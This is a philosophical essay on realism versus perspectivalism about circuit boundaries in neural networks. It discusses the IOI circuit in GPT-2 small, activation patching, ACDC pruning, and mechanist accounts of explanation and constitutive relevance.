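# Realism and perspectivalism about the boundaries of neural network circuits

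## Mechanisms, circuits and what it means to draw a boundary

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains the behaviour of neural networks by studying their internal computations. A typical explanation names a circuit, a small part of a network that produces one behaviour, such as completing a certain kind of sentence. Naming a circuit divides the network into components that belong to the circuit and those that don't, which are usually the great majority. The question is whether researchers find this boundary in the network or draw it themselves.

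Realists hold that a circuit's boundary is a fact about the network, which researchers can get right or wrong. Perspectivalists hold that the boundary depends partly on what the person explaining the network asks, why they ask it or which methods they use. Philosophers argued about the boundaries of mechanisms in muscles and brains before the debate about circuits in language models began, and their terms also work well for circuits.

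### Mechanisms and phenomena

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), philosophers of science came to use "mechanism" in the late twentieth century for a structure that explains what a whole does by the organisation and activities of its components. The philosophers who developed this idea are called new mechanists. Machamer, Darden and Craver's influential early paper *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000) analysed mechanisms as entities and activities organised so that they produce regular changes. Other new mechanists word it differently, but they agree that a mechanism consists of parts and their activities, organised so that together they are responsible for a phenomenon, which is the behaviour that people use the mechanism to explain.

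Kaiser's *The Components and Boundaries of Mechanisms* describes the components of muscle contraction as entities and activities. The entities include calcium ions, protein filaments and the sarcoplasmic reticulum, a compartment of the muscle cell that stores calcium. The activities are what these entities do. The reticulum releases calcium, which binds to a protein on the actin filament. This moves another protein out of the way so that myosin can bind to actin, and the two kinds of filament then slide past each other. Kaiser counts an entity as a component only if it takes part in some activity at least once while the mechanism runs, so a capacity that is never exercised does not count.

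On this view, a mechanism is always a mechanism *for* some phenomenon. A muscle cell does many things at once, so it has no single mechanism. Its mechanism for contraction includes only what is relevant to contraction. The boundary of a mechanism therefore need not follow any visible edge. As Kaiser points out, the mechanism for contraction includes neurotransmitters outside the membrane of the muscle fibre, and a mechanism usually includes far fewer entities than the object that contains it. The boundary must therefore be determined by relevance to the phenomenon, but philosophers disagree about the right test of relevance.

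Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, apply this notion of mechanism to neural networks. They treat a network as a complex system of many mechanisms, and note that one can represent a mechanism as a directed graph of its components. Such a graph is easy to write down for a network because its designers specified every connection.

### The network as a graph

Most research on circuits concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token's position. These lists together form the residual stream. Layer after layer, components read from the stream and add their results back to it. Attention heads carry information between positions: a head working at the last word of a sentence can attend to a name near the beginning, which means that it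 takes information from there. MLP blocks (short for multi-layer perceptron) transform the information at each position separately. In a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the effect of one layer as

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_{ℓ−1} is the stream as it enters layer ℓ, h′_ℓ is the stream after the layer's attention heads have added their output, and h_ℓ is the stream as it leaves the layer. (The formula omits a rescaling step.) Since every layer only adds to the stream, the final stream equals the initial encoding of the text plus everything the components have added. The network converts that sum into logits, one score for each possible next token, with higher scores for more probable tokens.

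Addition also means that a head in the tenth layer can read directly what a head in the second layer wrote. The computational graph, with components as nodes and the flow of their outputs as edges, therefore connects distant layers as well as neighbouring ones, which makes it large. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) report 32,000 edges for GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019 with twelve layers of twelve heads each. The number depends on how finely the researcher divides the model, because a node can be a whole head, one of the separate signals inside a head, a single neuron, or a head at one token position.

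A circuit is a subset of this graph that is said to be responsible for one behaviour. Researchers define the term differently. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, require only that the subgraph be responsible for the behaviour. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka add that it must be minimal. Barez and colleagues describe components that jointly contribute to a behaviour, and do not require minimality. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted many structurally different circuits for a single task. They count any sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the network's performance as a circuit, and acknowledge that this definition depends on the method. These definitions lead to different boundaries when a network contains redundant parts, as does the network containing the best-known circuit in the literature.

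### Removing parts and measuring the damage

Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so they named the task indirect object identification, or IOI. They measured performance by subtracting the logit of the wrong name (John) from the logit of the right one (Mary). Across 100,000 such sentences, this logit difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

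Researchers find out which heads matter by ablating them. Ablating a component means replacing its activation, the numbers it outputs, with values that carry no useful information, because later components still need an input. The simplest replacement is zero, but Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average activation as a kind of constant background. They instead used averages over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. Such an average preserves the information that a name stands in a certain place, but not which name it is or that one of the names occurred twice.

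Activation patching makes the replacement more specific: the new value comes from the same component's activation on another input. It takes three runs. A clean run processes the original sentence. A corrupted run processes a version that lacks the crucial information, for instance one with three different names. In the patched run the researcher repeats one of the two, but swaps in the chosen component's activation from the other and lets the rest of the computation proceed. Where the clean run is the starting point, the effect of a component S is

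effect of S = m(clean run) − m(clean run with S overwritten)

with m a score such as the logit difference. Researchers call this direction noising, since it inserts a corrupted value into a healthy run, and it tests whether the component is necessary. Denoising goes the other way. It restores one clean value in a corrupted run and tests whether that is sufficient to bring the right answer back. One can also patch a single edge of the graph, so that only one recipient of a component's output sees the change.

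Researchers use these operations to score a candidate circuit. They ablate everything outside it and measure its faithfulness, which is how close its performance comes to the whole network's. Wang and colleagues write F(M) for the full model's average logit difference and F(C) for the circuit's, and want the gap |F(M) − F(C)| to be small. For the circuit they published, the gap was 0.46, or 13% of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit retained 87% of the model's performance.

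### The circuit in GPT-2 small and its backup heads

The published circuit contains 26 attention heads in seven classes. Wang and colleagues traced it backwards from the output, but it is easier to follow forwards. When the model reaches the second "John", Duplicate Token Heads attend back to the first one and register that the name has occurred before. Induction Heads, working with Previous Token Heads, provide the same signal by another route. At the end of the sentence, four S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) use this signal to make three Name Mover Heads attend less to "John". The Name Mover Heads attend to the remaining name instead and copy it into the output. Two Negative Name Mover Heads do the reverse, making the correct answer less likely. Wang and colleagues guess that these heads help the model hedge its predictions, which would reduce its loss when it is wrong.

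Wang and colleagues discovered the remaining eight heads when they ablated all three Name Movers at once to check for anything they had missed. They expected the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads, which had contributed little before, took over the copying. The researchers called these Backup Name Mover Heads and suggested that the model acquired them through dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so rewards robustness. The count of eight was partly a convention, since they "arbitrarily chose" the heads that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%. They reported that the exact selection makes little difference to how the circuit behaves.

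Faithfulness alone does not justify including the backup heads in the circuit. Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit without backup or negative heads, and its gap to the full model was 0.1, smaller than the 0.46 of the circuit they published. They included the backups because they imposed two further criteria, completeness and minimality. Completeness requires that, for any set K of heads in the circuit, removing K from the circuit C and from the whole model M leaves similar performance F, so that |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small. A circuit without backups fails this test when K is the set of Name Movers, because removing them breaks the circuit while the full model can still do the task. Minimality is meant to exclude unnecessary heads. It requires that for each head in the circuit there is some set K such that, once K is removed, removing that head as well changes performance.

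The published circuit passed the minimality test, with every head contributing at least 1% of the original logit difference under some condition. It met the completeness criterion only in part. There are too many possible sets K to test them all. Random sets and whole classes of heads produced small discrepancies, but a search for bad cases found discrepancies of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's entire score. Wang and colleagues also considered only attention heads as candidates for the circuit and left the MLP blocks in place throughout, although the model could no longer do the task when they ablated every MLP block after the first layer.

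This work is now old and concerns a model that was small even in 2022, but it remains a common reference point. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), for example, studies the same task in the same model, partly because its results can be compared with earlier work on the circuit.

### Automated pruning

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand. Conmy and colleagues described the procedure that such studies had in common. The researcher first picks a behaviour, a set of prompts that elicit it and a score, then decides how finely to divide the network into nodes. Finally, the researcher runs a long series of patching experiments to remove whatever the behaviour does not need. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), automates this last step, which is the most laborious.

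ACDC starts with the complete graph and works from the output back towards the input. At each node, it tests the incoming edges one by one in the network as pruned so far. It replaces the signal on an edge with its value from a corrupted prompt and checks how much this increases the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the pruned network's predictions and those of the full model. This divergence is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the increase is below a threshold τ, ACDC permanently deletes the edge; otherwise it keeps it.

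On one task, in which GPT-2 small must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges, all of which earlier manual work had found. The number of edges kept depends on the threshold τ. In a small model that completes Python documentation, Conmy and colleagues obtained 258 edges with τ = 0.005 and 34 with τ = 0.095. The order in which the algorithm tests edges can also matter, because each deletion changes the network used for later tests. When components are redundant, the order can determine which of them ends up in the circuit.

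### A worked example with three parts

Real networks blur the issue with partial effects and noisy measurements, so it helps to have a case in which everything is known. Take a system with three parts, A, B1 and B2. The output is correct if A works and at least one of B1 and B2 works. Both B1 and B2 run on every input, side by side, so neither is an idle spare. Wang and colleagues used a similar case, two identical circuits whose results pass through an OR operation, to explain why faithfulness was not enough for them. With three parts there are eight possible combinations:

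| Parts left working | Output |
|---|---|
| A, B1, B2 | correct |
| A, B1 | correct |
| A, B2 | correct |
| B1, B2 | wrong |
| A | wrong |
| B1 | wrong |
| B2 | wrong |
| none | wrong |

Now apply three rules for deciding which parts belong to the circuit.

One rule is to remove parts one at a time, putting each back before testing the next, and to count a part as a member of the circuit if removing it spoils the output. Removing A makes the output wrong. Removing only B1 or only B2 leaves it correct, because each compensates for the loss of the other. The rule therefore identifies the circuit as {A}. Yet A on its own gives the wrong output, so this circuit cannot produce the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Under this rule, the Name Movers in GPT-2 small would look nearly dispensable, much like B1, because removing all three reduced performance by only 5%.

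If the rule is to find the smallest sufficient set, the pairs {A, B1} and {A, B2} tie, because both are perfectly faithful and no single part gives a correct output. Which pair a pruning algorithm keeps depends on the order in which it tests the parts. If it tests B1 first, it finds that nothing changes without B1 and deletes it permanently. B2 is then indispensable, so the algorithm keeps it along with A. Conmy and colleagues observed this in a tiny transformer they built, in which two heads feed an OR gate, a unit that responds if either input is on. The pruning algorithm ACDC discarded whichever head it tested first and kept the other. A rival method, which ranks heads by an importance score, recovered neither.

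Another criterion includes a part if, in some state of the other parts, removing it turns a correct output into a wrong one. A qualifies, and so do B1 and B2, because each makes the difference when the other is disabled. The resulting circuit, {A, B1, B2}, is the one that satisfies both completeness and minimality. Without B2, the circuit {A, B1} fails completeness, since removing B1 disables the circuit while the full system still works. B2 also passes the minimality test, with K = {B1}.

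Researchers know that removing components one at a time can miss redundant ones, and they have ways around this. In *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), Heimersheim and Nanda explain that when an output needs both of its inputs, noising reveals both and denoising reveals neither. When either input is enough (an OR gate), the reverse is true. In the three-part system, if A is working and B1 and B2 are both switched off, restoring either B1 or B2 therefore rescues the output. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) shows that noising cannot fully recover OR gates in general, and notes that most current search methods rely on noising. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) proposes running both noising and denoising and combining the results.

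Such remedies help a researcher who has overlooked B2, but the table for the three-part system already lists the outcome of every possible ablation, including those of B2. All three rules are consistent with every row, yet one returns {A}, another returns a tie between {A, B1} and {A, B2}, and the third returns {A, B1, B2}.

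## The ontic and epistemic views of explanation, and the separate question about boundaries

Every ablation result fits all three circuits, and we cannot choose among them by deciding what an explanation is. Philosophers of science disagree about whether an explanation is a thing in the world or a description that somebody gives, but neither answer settles where boundaries come from. If the explanation of a behaviour is the mechanism itself, it doesn't follow that the mechanism's edges are already there in the network, nor does it follow from an explanation's being a description that whoever writes it decides what goes in.

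### Explanations as things in the world

The terms come from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who in *Scientific Explanation* (1984) distinguished the epistemic and ontic conceptions of explanation from a third, the modal conception, which concerns whether an event had to happen. On the epistemic conception, in its classic form, an explanation is an argument that deduces a description of the event from laws and starting conditions. On the ontic conception, explaining an event means showing how it fits into patterns in nature, which are usually causal. The classic epistemic view had trouble with the direction of explanation. As Hochstein recalls in *Mechanistic Mayhem*, one can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow does not explain the height.

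Craver (2014), in *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*, takes the ontic conception further and treats the mechanism itself as the explanation. Craver separates four things that English speakers call explanations. A teacher explains the action potential, the electrical pulse of a nerve cell, to a class. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, a mathematical model of the pulse, also explain it, as does the mental picture of a student who has understood the lesson. The flow of sodium and potassium ions across the cell membrane explains it too, and Craver calls this an ontic explanation because, unlike the other three, it doesn't depend on someone who thinks or communicates. In GPT-2 small, the ontic explanation of indirect object identification (IOI) would be the heads themselves, attending and copying, and the published diagram of 26 heads would be a description of it.

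Craver argues partly from how people use the word "explanation". It makes sense to say that undiscovered phenomena have explanations, or that some phenomena have explanations too complex for anyone ever to understand. These sentences would be nonsense if every explanation needed somebody to represent it, so Craver concludes that "explanation" must have a sense that requires no explainer. This argument establishes little beyond usage. Craver remarks in a footnote that the German verb *erklären* lacks the ambiguity because it contains the idea of making something clear, and a thesis about the nature of explanation should not depend on the language used to argue for it.

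Craver's other argument, about how scientists judge explanations, is better. Suppose the teacher tells the class that black holes inside the cell produce action potentials. The students may follow the lecture and repeat it correctly in the exam, but they have only the illusion of understanding, because cells do not work like that. A description can also be true without explaining. Hodgkin and Huxley's equations describe very accurately how the membrane's conductance changes with voltage, but nobody knew how the membrane does this until other scientists discovered channels that open and close. Similarly, if one neuron drives two others, a model can predict the activity of one of the two from that of the other without explaining either. Craver argues that in all these cases scientists judge a description by whether it captures the causes and parts responsible, so the standard for an explanation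 comes from the mechanism itself.

Craver adds that ontic explanations consist of "all and only the relevant features" of the mechanism. Such a set of features has a definite boundary, so the ontic view seems to imply realism about boundaries. But Craver's argument about black holes shows that a description can be wrong about a cell, and does not establish what makes a feature relevant. A description can be wrong about a cell even if there are several right places to stop describing it.

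### Explanations as descriptions

William Bechtel is the main defender of the epistemic conception among the new mechanists, but does not think that explanations are deductions from laws. In *Explanation*, Bechtel and Abrahamsen hold that explaining is a cognitive activity that people carry out with representations, such as diagrams, equations, physical models or mental images. They argue that a biologist who gives an incorrect explanation has appealed to a mechanism that does not operate in nature, so the biologist must have offered a representation. They also point out that mechanisms often operated long before scientists discovered them and used them to explain anything. Illari (2013), in *Mechanistic Explanation*, reports another of Bechtel's arguments, that a cause may be gone by the time someone cites it. Cells usually break down messenger RNA right after using it to build a protein,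 and Bechtel thinks that something that no longer exists cannot now be explaining the protein.

Hochstein generalizes the argument from mistakes, arguing that explanations, unlike mechanisms, can be right or wrong. Craver accepts this about mechanisms and concludes that the word "explanation" has more than one use. So the argument shows that some explanations are representations, which Craver never denied. Bechtel and Abrahamsen accept that there is something to represent, since they call mechanisms "real systems in nature" and say that a correct model accurately describes relevant aspects of the mechanism at work.

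Illari thinks that neither side can win the debate as it stands, because Craver assumes that some explanations are causes, Bechtel assumes that all explaining is something people do, and each rejects the other's assumption. Illari proposes to ask instead what makes a mechanistic explanation good, and answers that it must describe the entities and activities that really produce the phenomenon, and how they are organised. It must also give scientists a model that they can understand, manipulate and communicate. A scientist who points at something in the laboratory and says "that's what does it" may be right, but gives colleagues little they can use. A toddler can learn something about pregnancy from being told that the baby is growing in mummy's stomach, even though this is false.

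On Illari's reading, Craver and Bechtel already accept both demands. Craver grants that the facts about a mechanism do not determine how to draw a diagram of it or build a usable model. Bechtel insists that researchers map each operation onto a physical part, since otherwise they have only a story about how the system might work. They still disagree about which demand is more fundamental, and Illari shows that the same argument works for either side. Craver says that one can predict a phenomenon without explaining it, so explanations must identify causes. Bechtel could reply that one can identify the cause without explaining anything, so explanations must convey understanding. Each argument puts one demand first only by assuming that meeting it is the main purpose of explanation.

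This seems right, and it leaves little of the original dispute. More important for circuits, Illari also remarks that it is often impossible to know which of the two demands a feature of an explanation serves. Scientists look for simple explanations, but the simplicity may reflect human limits and preferences more than the world. The same doubt applies to sparse circuits. The circuit that the pruning algorithm ACDC found for completing dates may be small because the network uses few edges for that task, or because the researchers set the algorithm to return something a person could read.

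### Four combinations

Whether explanations are things or descriptions is a separate question from whether a mechanism's boundary is a fact about the system, so a person can hold any of the four combinations of answers.

The familiar position combines the ontic view with realism about boundaries. On this position, an explanation is part of the world and ends where the mechanism ends. Kaiser attributes such realism to Stuart Glennan, another new mechanist, and more tentatively to Craver, partly because of Craver's ontic conception of explanation.

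One can equally hold that explanations are descriptions and that the boundaries they describe are real. People make maps, but an island has a shore whether or not anyone has mapped it. Bechtel and Abrahamsen's account is compatible with this view, because they treat mechanisms as real and models as more or less accurate. Interpretability researchers hold something like it if they regard a circuit diagram as a hypothesis about which attention heads perform the computation, and expect experiments to show whether it is correct.

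Bechtel later gave the opposite answer about boundaries, arguing that scientists impose them, and so combined the epistemic view with antirealism. Bokulich's *Toward an Eikonic Conception of Explanation* (2016) could lead to a similar position. Bokulich rejects the ontic conception altogether and argues that scientists explain, in the first instance, a particular representation of the phenomenon that belongs to a research programme. The explainer therefore helps settle what the phenomenon is, but this leaves open whether the explainer has anything to decide after that.

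The remaining combination, an ontic view of explanation without realism about boundaries, is consistent. "The nearest hospital" refers to different buildings depending on where the speaker stands, but each is a real building. Similarly, the explanation of a behaviour could be a real set of components even if the explainer's interests determined which set it was. Salmon could not have accepted this, because he denies, in a passage that Craver quotes, that explanations have "pragmatic dimensions" outside the realm of human psychology. Later ontic theorists are more flexible. Lee and Dewhurst (2021), in *The mechanistic stance*, report that Craver considers the functions of a mechanism's parts to be perspectival, because every part has many effects and the explainer's purposes determine which of them to call its function. They also quote Glennan, who holds that perspectives are essential to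 science but that the entities seen from them are real.

### What could depend on the explainer

Glennan thus counts as a realist in Kaiser's survey and as a perspectivist in Lee and Dewhurst's, so these labels must be too coarse. Both sides can agree that people choose which phenomenon to explain, and that a different choice can produce a different boundary. In the IOI study, Wang and colleagues scored GPT-2 small by the difference between the logits of the two names. A component that raised both logits equally would leave this score unchanged, so it would not count as relevant. But it might be essential to explaining why the model continues the sentence with a name rather than a word like "the".

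Kaiser describes how a realist can accept this. The realist grants that scientists' interests determine which phenomenon they study, but maintains that once they have specified it sufficiently, the boundary of its mechanism is fixed too. This position is conditional realism. Weak perspectivalism is the view that boundaries depend on interests only through the choice of phenomenon. The two are compatible, because both treat the boundary as a function of two things:

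boundary = f(system, phenomenon)

A weak perspectivalist emphasises that people choose the phenomenon to be explained, and a conditional realist emphasises that people's interests affect the boundaries in no other way. Someone who says that boundaries depend on our interests may therefore not disagree with someone who replies that boundaries are real.

Strong perspectivalism adds a third term:

boundary = f(system, phenomenon, explainer)

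On this view, two researchers could study the same network and the same precisely specified behaviour, draw different boundaries, and both be right. Actual differences in where researchers draw boundaries do not establish this view, since one of them may have made a mistake or lacked data. The disagreement is over whether anything still depends on the explainer once the phenomenon is fixed.

Lee and Dewhurst have a similar scale with three grades. The weakest, phenomenon perspectivism, is only the claim that scientists select what to explain. The moderate grade, pattern perspectivism, adds that explainers have to recognise patterns in how a system is organised. A pattern is a regularity that allows a shorter description of the data. Patterns exist in the data independently of the observer, and the phenomenon determines which ones matter, so a conditional realist can accept this grade as well.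 The strongest, hierarchy perspectivism, is the claim that the way mechanisms nest inside larger mechanisms depends on the functions that people assign to the parts. A part usually belongs to several larger systems, and assigning it a function places it in one of them. For instance, saying that the heart's function is to pump blood places it in the cardiovascular system.

Even hierarchy perspectivism need not amount to strong perspectivalism about boundaries. If the phenomenon is the circulation of blood, that may already settle which of the heart's effects is its function, without any further choice by the explainer. Much therefore depends on how the phenomenon is specified. In the earlier system, A must work together with either B1 or B2. If someone asks whether B2 belongs to the circuit, a conditional realist can reply that the question is incomplete, because producing the correct output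 is one phenomenon and continuing to produce it after damage is another. This reply is fair, but a realist cannot give it every time, because if every difference between two researchers were treated as a difference in phenomenon, no evidence could count against conditional realism.

### What "ontic" means in mechanistic interpretability

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define mechanistic interpretability as the study of explanations of neural networks that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. Model-level explanations concern the network itself rather than the surrounding software that samples words or calls tools. Causal-mechanistic explanations follow the process from cause to effect without gaps. Falsifiable explanations are ones that evidence could refute. Ontic explanations, in their usage,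 consist of real entities, whereas epistemic explanations may use idealisations that help people understand or predict but do not correspond to anything real.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give two examples. Someone might say that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed the pen. This explanation lists causes in order, but it is not ontic because the aether does not exist. The statement that a cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten atoms is ontic, although it omits the steps in between. In both examples, they are classifying statements. For Craver, the statement about tungsten is a text, and only the tungsten itself could be an ontic explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition also requires explanations to be both ontic and falsifiable. Nothing could be both in Craver's sense, because a mechanism is not a claim that evidence could refute.

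Ayonrinde and Jaburi's counterpart to Craver's ontic explanation is the ur-explanation, an idealised explanation of a network's behaviour on some set of inputs in terms of the structures that the network learned in training. They think that a trained network already contains this explanation, and they use a version of the no-miracles argument for scientific realism to argue that there is only one. A researcher's explanation is explanatorily faithful to the extent that it gives the right activations at every layer. This is stricter than the usual standard of faithfulness for circuits, which concerns only the output.

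In the same paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi also hold that the best explanation is relative to the interpreter. It is theory-laden because it depends on the interpreter's concepts and prior beliefs, and on what the interpreter finds easy to understand. It is also value-laden because it depends on the interpreter's goals. For example, someone who needs guarantees about a safety-critical system needs more precision than someone who only wants to steer a model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and add that one must also choose the metric that defines precision.

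An explanation can be ontic in their sense and still be relative to the interpreter, as far as precision is concerned. A road map and a hiking map of the same valley suit different people, and both can be accurate. An explanation is acceptable only if its entities are real, and the interpreter's goals determine which acceptable explanation is best. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), likewise requires explanations to be ontic and says that a good one helps the listener comprehend the phenomenon. These are essentially Illari's two demands, and a conditional realist can accept both.

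But this works only if the less precise explanation omits things without contradicting the more precise one. ACDC, for instance, returns a larger circuit at a low threshold than at a high one. If the larger circuit includes every edge of the smaller, the smaller can be treated as a summary of it. But a difference in precision does not explain why the smaller circuit would contain edges that the larger one excludes.

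Theory-ladenness causes more trouble. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's example is the sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a network's activations as combinations of "features", which people can often interpret. Its users don't specify which features to look for, but they do assume that only a few features are active at a time and that features add up linearly. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, researchers may adopt such assumptions because they have grounds to think that the assumptions fit the data, or because they expect them to yield structures that people understand more easily. Assumptions made for the first reason can turn out to be false, and a realist has no objection to them. But the fact that a feature is easy to understand is no evidence that the network uses it.

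Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt tests from Jacqueline Harding's work for whether a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and inserting the pattern must be able to make the network treat an input that lacks the property as if it had it. These tests can rule out features that can be read from the activations but that the network doesn't use. They do not guarantee that only one set of features will pass, so the two claims are fully compatible only if the ur-explanation is unique.

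Even a unique ur-explanation would not show where a circuit ends. A complete record of the network's computation is as explanatorily faithful as possible under the formal definition, since it matches every activation exactly. But it leaves nothing out, so it draws no boundary. In the three-part system, it would list what A, B1 and B2 did without settling whether B2 belongs to the circuit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that such a record is always available, but they do not consider it a good explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating. These are shortcomings for a reader, so if they were the only reason to leave components out, the boundary would depend on the reader. A realist has to leave components out because they are irrelevant to the behaviour, and so needs a test of relevance that does not depend on what anyone finds convenient.

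## Realism: criteria for what belongs to a mechanism

A realist who leaves components out of a circuit because they are irrelevant has to explain what makes a component relevant. Philosophers have proposed several criteria, mostly with cells and nervous systems in mind. Transformers are well suited to testing these criteria because researchers can read and overwrite every part of a transformer.

### The argument for conditional realism

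Conditional realism, which Kaiser finds in Glennan and, more tentatively, in Craver, rests on a short argument:

1. Explainers choose which phenomenon to explain.
2. Once they have fixed the phenomenon, whether a part is relevant to it is a causal fact about the system.
3. Therefore the system, and not the explainer, fixes the boundary of the mechanism.

Perspectivalists accept the first premise too. Researchers don't always settle on a phenomenon before they start, and they sometimes redescribe what a mechanism does as they learn more about it. This doesn't undermine the realist's claim, which is about the boundary that goes with a given description, however many revisions led to it. The second premise is also plausible, because overwriting an attention head either changes the logit difference or doesn't, regardless of who runs the experiment.

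But the conclusion does not yet follow, because "relevant" could stand for several causal relations, each objective and each picking out different parts. Area and population are both objective facts about cities, but someone who asks for the largest city still has to choose between them. Relevance might also belong to sets of parts rather than single parts, and several sets might qualify. The realist therefore needs one criterion that selects exactly one set of parts for each phenomenon, and a reason for preferring it that doesn't depend on the explainer's convenience.

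Kaiser describes why a realist would expect there to be a criterion for what belongs to a mechanism. If nothing settles which entities and activities belong to which mechanism, then it seems that there are no mechanisms, only entities and activities. This would be awkward for a philosophy built on mechanisms, but that doesn't show that a suitable criterion exists.

### Natural boundaries

Many biological objects have visible edges, such as an insect's exoskeleton or the mountains around an ecosystem. As the example of muscle contraction showed, a mechanism can extend beyond such an edge and usually leaves out much of what lies within it. Kaiser concludes that being inside a natural boundary is neither necessary nor sufficient for being a component of a mechanism.

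A transformer's layers and heads provide a list of candidate parts for a circuit, but their boundaries do not determine which parts belong to it either. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, the Name Mover Heads depend on S-Inhibition Heads, which depend on Induction Heads, which depend on Previous Token Heads. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and cannot read each other's output, so this chain needs at least four layers. Four layers contain 48 heads, but the whole published circuit has only 26, so it crosses layer boundaries and leaves out many of the heads within those layers. Kaiser makes the same distinction in biology, where natural boundaries help to identify the parts of an organism but not the components of a mechanism.

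### Strength of interaction

Another criterion goes back to Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Simon called a system nearly decomposable if its parts fall into groups that interact strongly within themselves and only weakly with each other. In a table of how strongly each part affects every other, with the members of each group listed together, the large numbers form square blocks along the diagonal, and the numbers elsewhere are small but not zero. Over short periods, each group behaves almost independently of the rest. Over long periods, it responds to the other groups only in aggregate. If mechanisms were groups of this kind, their boundaries would lie where interaction drops off.

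Kaiser doubts that this works for mechanisms. The strengths of different interactions are hard to compare, and someone has to set a threshold for what counts as weak, which will probably depend on the researchers' purposes. Kaiser also repeats Craver's objection that interaction strength cannot exclude background conditions, which a mechanism needs in order to run at all, or sterile effects, which are by-products that contribute nothing to the phenomenon. A conditional realist has a further reason to want a different criterion, because Simon's groups are the same whatever people want to explain, whereas a muscle cell is supposed to have a different mechanism for each thing it does.

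In a transformer, every component reads from and writes to the same residual stream, so the architecture does not isolate one group of components from another. Training could still make the network nearly decomposable into separate groups, because each head reads only certain combinations of the numbers in the stream and is hardly affected by heads that write to other combinations.

The choice of threshold would not matter if there were a clear gap between strong and weak interactions, because any threshold within the gap would give the same groups. Results from the pruning algorithm ACDC are some evidence against such a gap, although ACDC measures each edge's effect on one behaviour rather than interaction strength in general. In the small model that completes Python documentation, the circuit shrank to a fraction of its size as the threshold rose, so there was evidently no gap across that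 range.

### Mutual manipulability

The most influential criterion is the one that Craver drew from laboratory practice in *Explaining the Brain* (2007). Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, restate it as a sufficient condition. The activity of a part is relevant to the behaviour of a system if

- the part belongs to the system,
- some change to the part's activity changes the system's behaviour, and
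- some change to the system's behaviour changes the part's activity.

Their main example is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs up when someone taps its head. In a bottom-up experiment, a researcher disables a touch-sensitive neuron called ALML to see whether the tapped worm still backs up, or stimulates the neuron to see whether an untapped worm does. In a top-down experiment, the researcher taps the worm and records what the neuron does.

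Craver requires both directions because each excludes something the other would let in. People cannot complete unfinished words if their hearts stop, but completing words does not change the heartbeat. Craver therefore classes the heartbeat as a background condition, as Krickel (2018) explains in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*. Blood flow in the brain is the reverse case. It rises when people perform a mental task, but preventing the rise does not stop them from performing it, so Craver treats it as a mere correlate in a passage of his book that Baumgartner and Casini (2025) quote in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*.

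Both kinds of experiment are easy to run on a transformer. A researcher can patch a head and measure the logit difference, or change the names in the prompt and record the head's activation. The counterpart to the heartbeat is a component that adds the same numbers to the residual stream whatever the prompt. Replacing its output with zeros may disrupt later components, but replacing it with its average over prompts changes nothing, because the output always equals that average. Ablation with averages therefore leaves such components out of the circuit, while ablation with zeros can include them. Mutual manipulability gives a realist a reason to prefer averages, because it treats constant components as background conditions.

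The choice of prompts to average over still matters. Wang and colleagues averaged over similar sentences, so a head that detects only that some name is in a certain position would count as background. If they had averaged over arbitrary text, the same head could count as a component. A conditional realist can reply that the choice of comparison is part of the phenomenon.

The criterion also leaves part of the boundary open. Craver added that a part is irrelevant if manipulation fails in both directions. If it succeeds in only one, Craver and colleagues say, the criterion doesn't settle whether the part belongs to the mechanism. Strictly applied, it therefore excludes neither the heartbeat nor the blood flow. Baumgartner and Casini point out that Craver used it to exclude such things anyway, and they argue that a theory meant to identify all and only the components must be able to exclude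 them.

### Can anyone intervene on a whole?

The top-down condition has a more basic problem. Craver took the idea of an intervention from James Woodward's theory of causation, in which X causes Y if some ideal intervention on X changes Y. Roughly, an intervention on X is ideal if it can affect Y only through X. Without this restriction, the theory would wrongly imply that a barometer causes storms, because lowering the air pressure makes the barometer fall and also brings on a storm.

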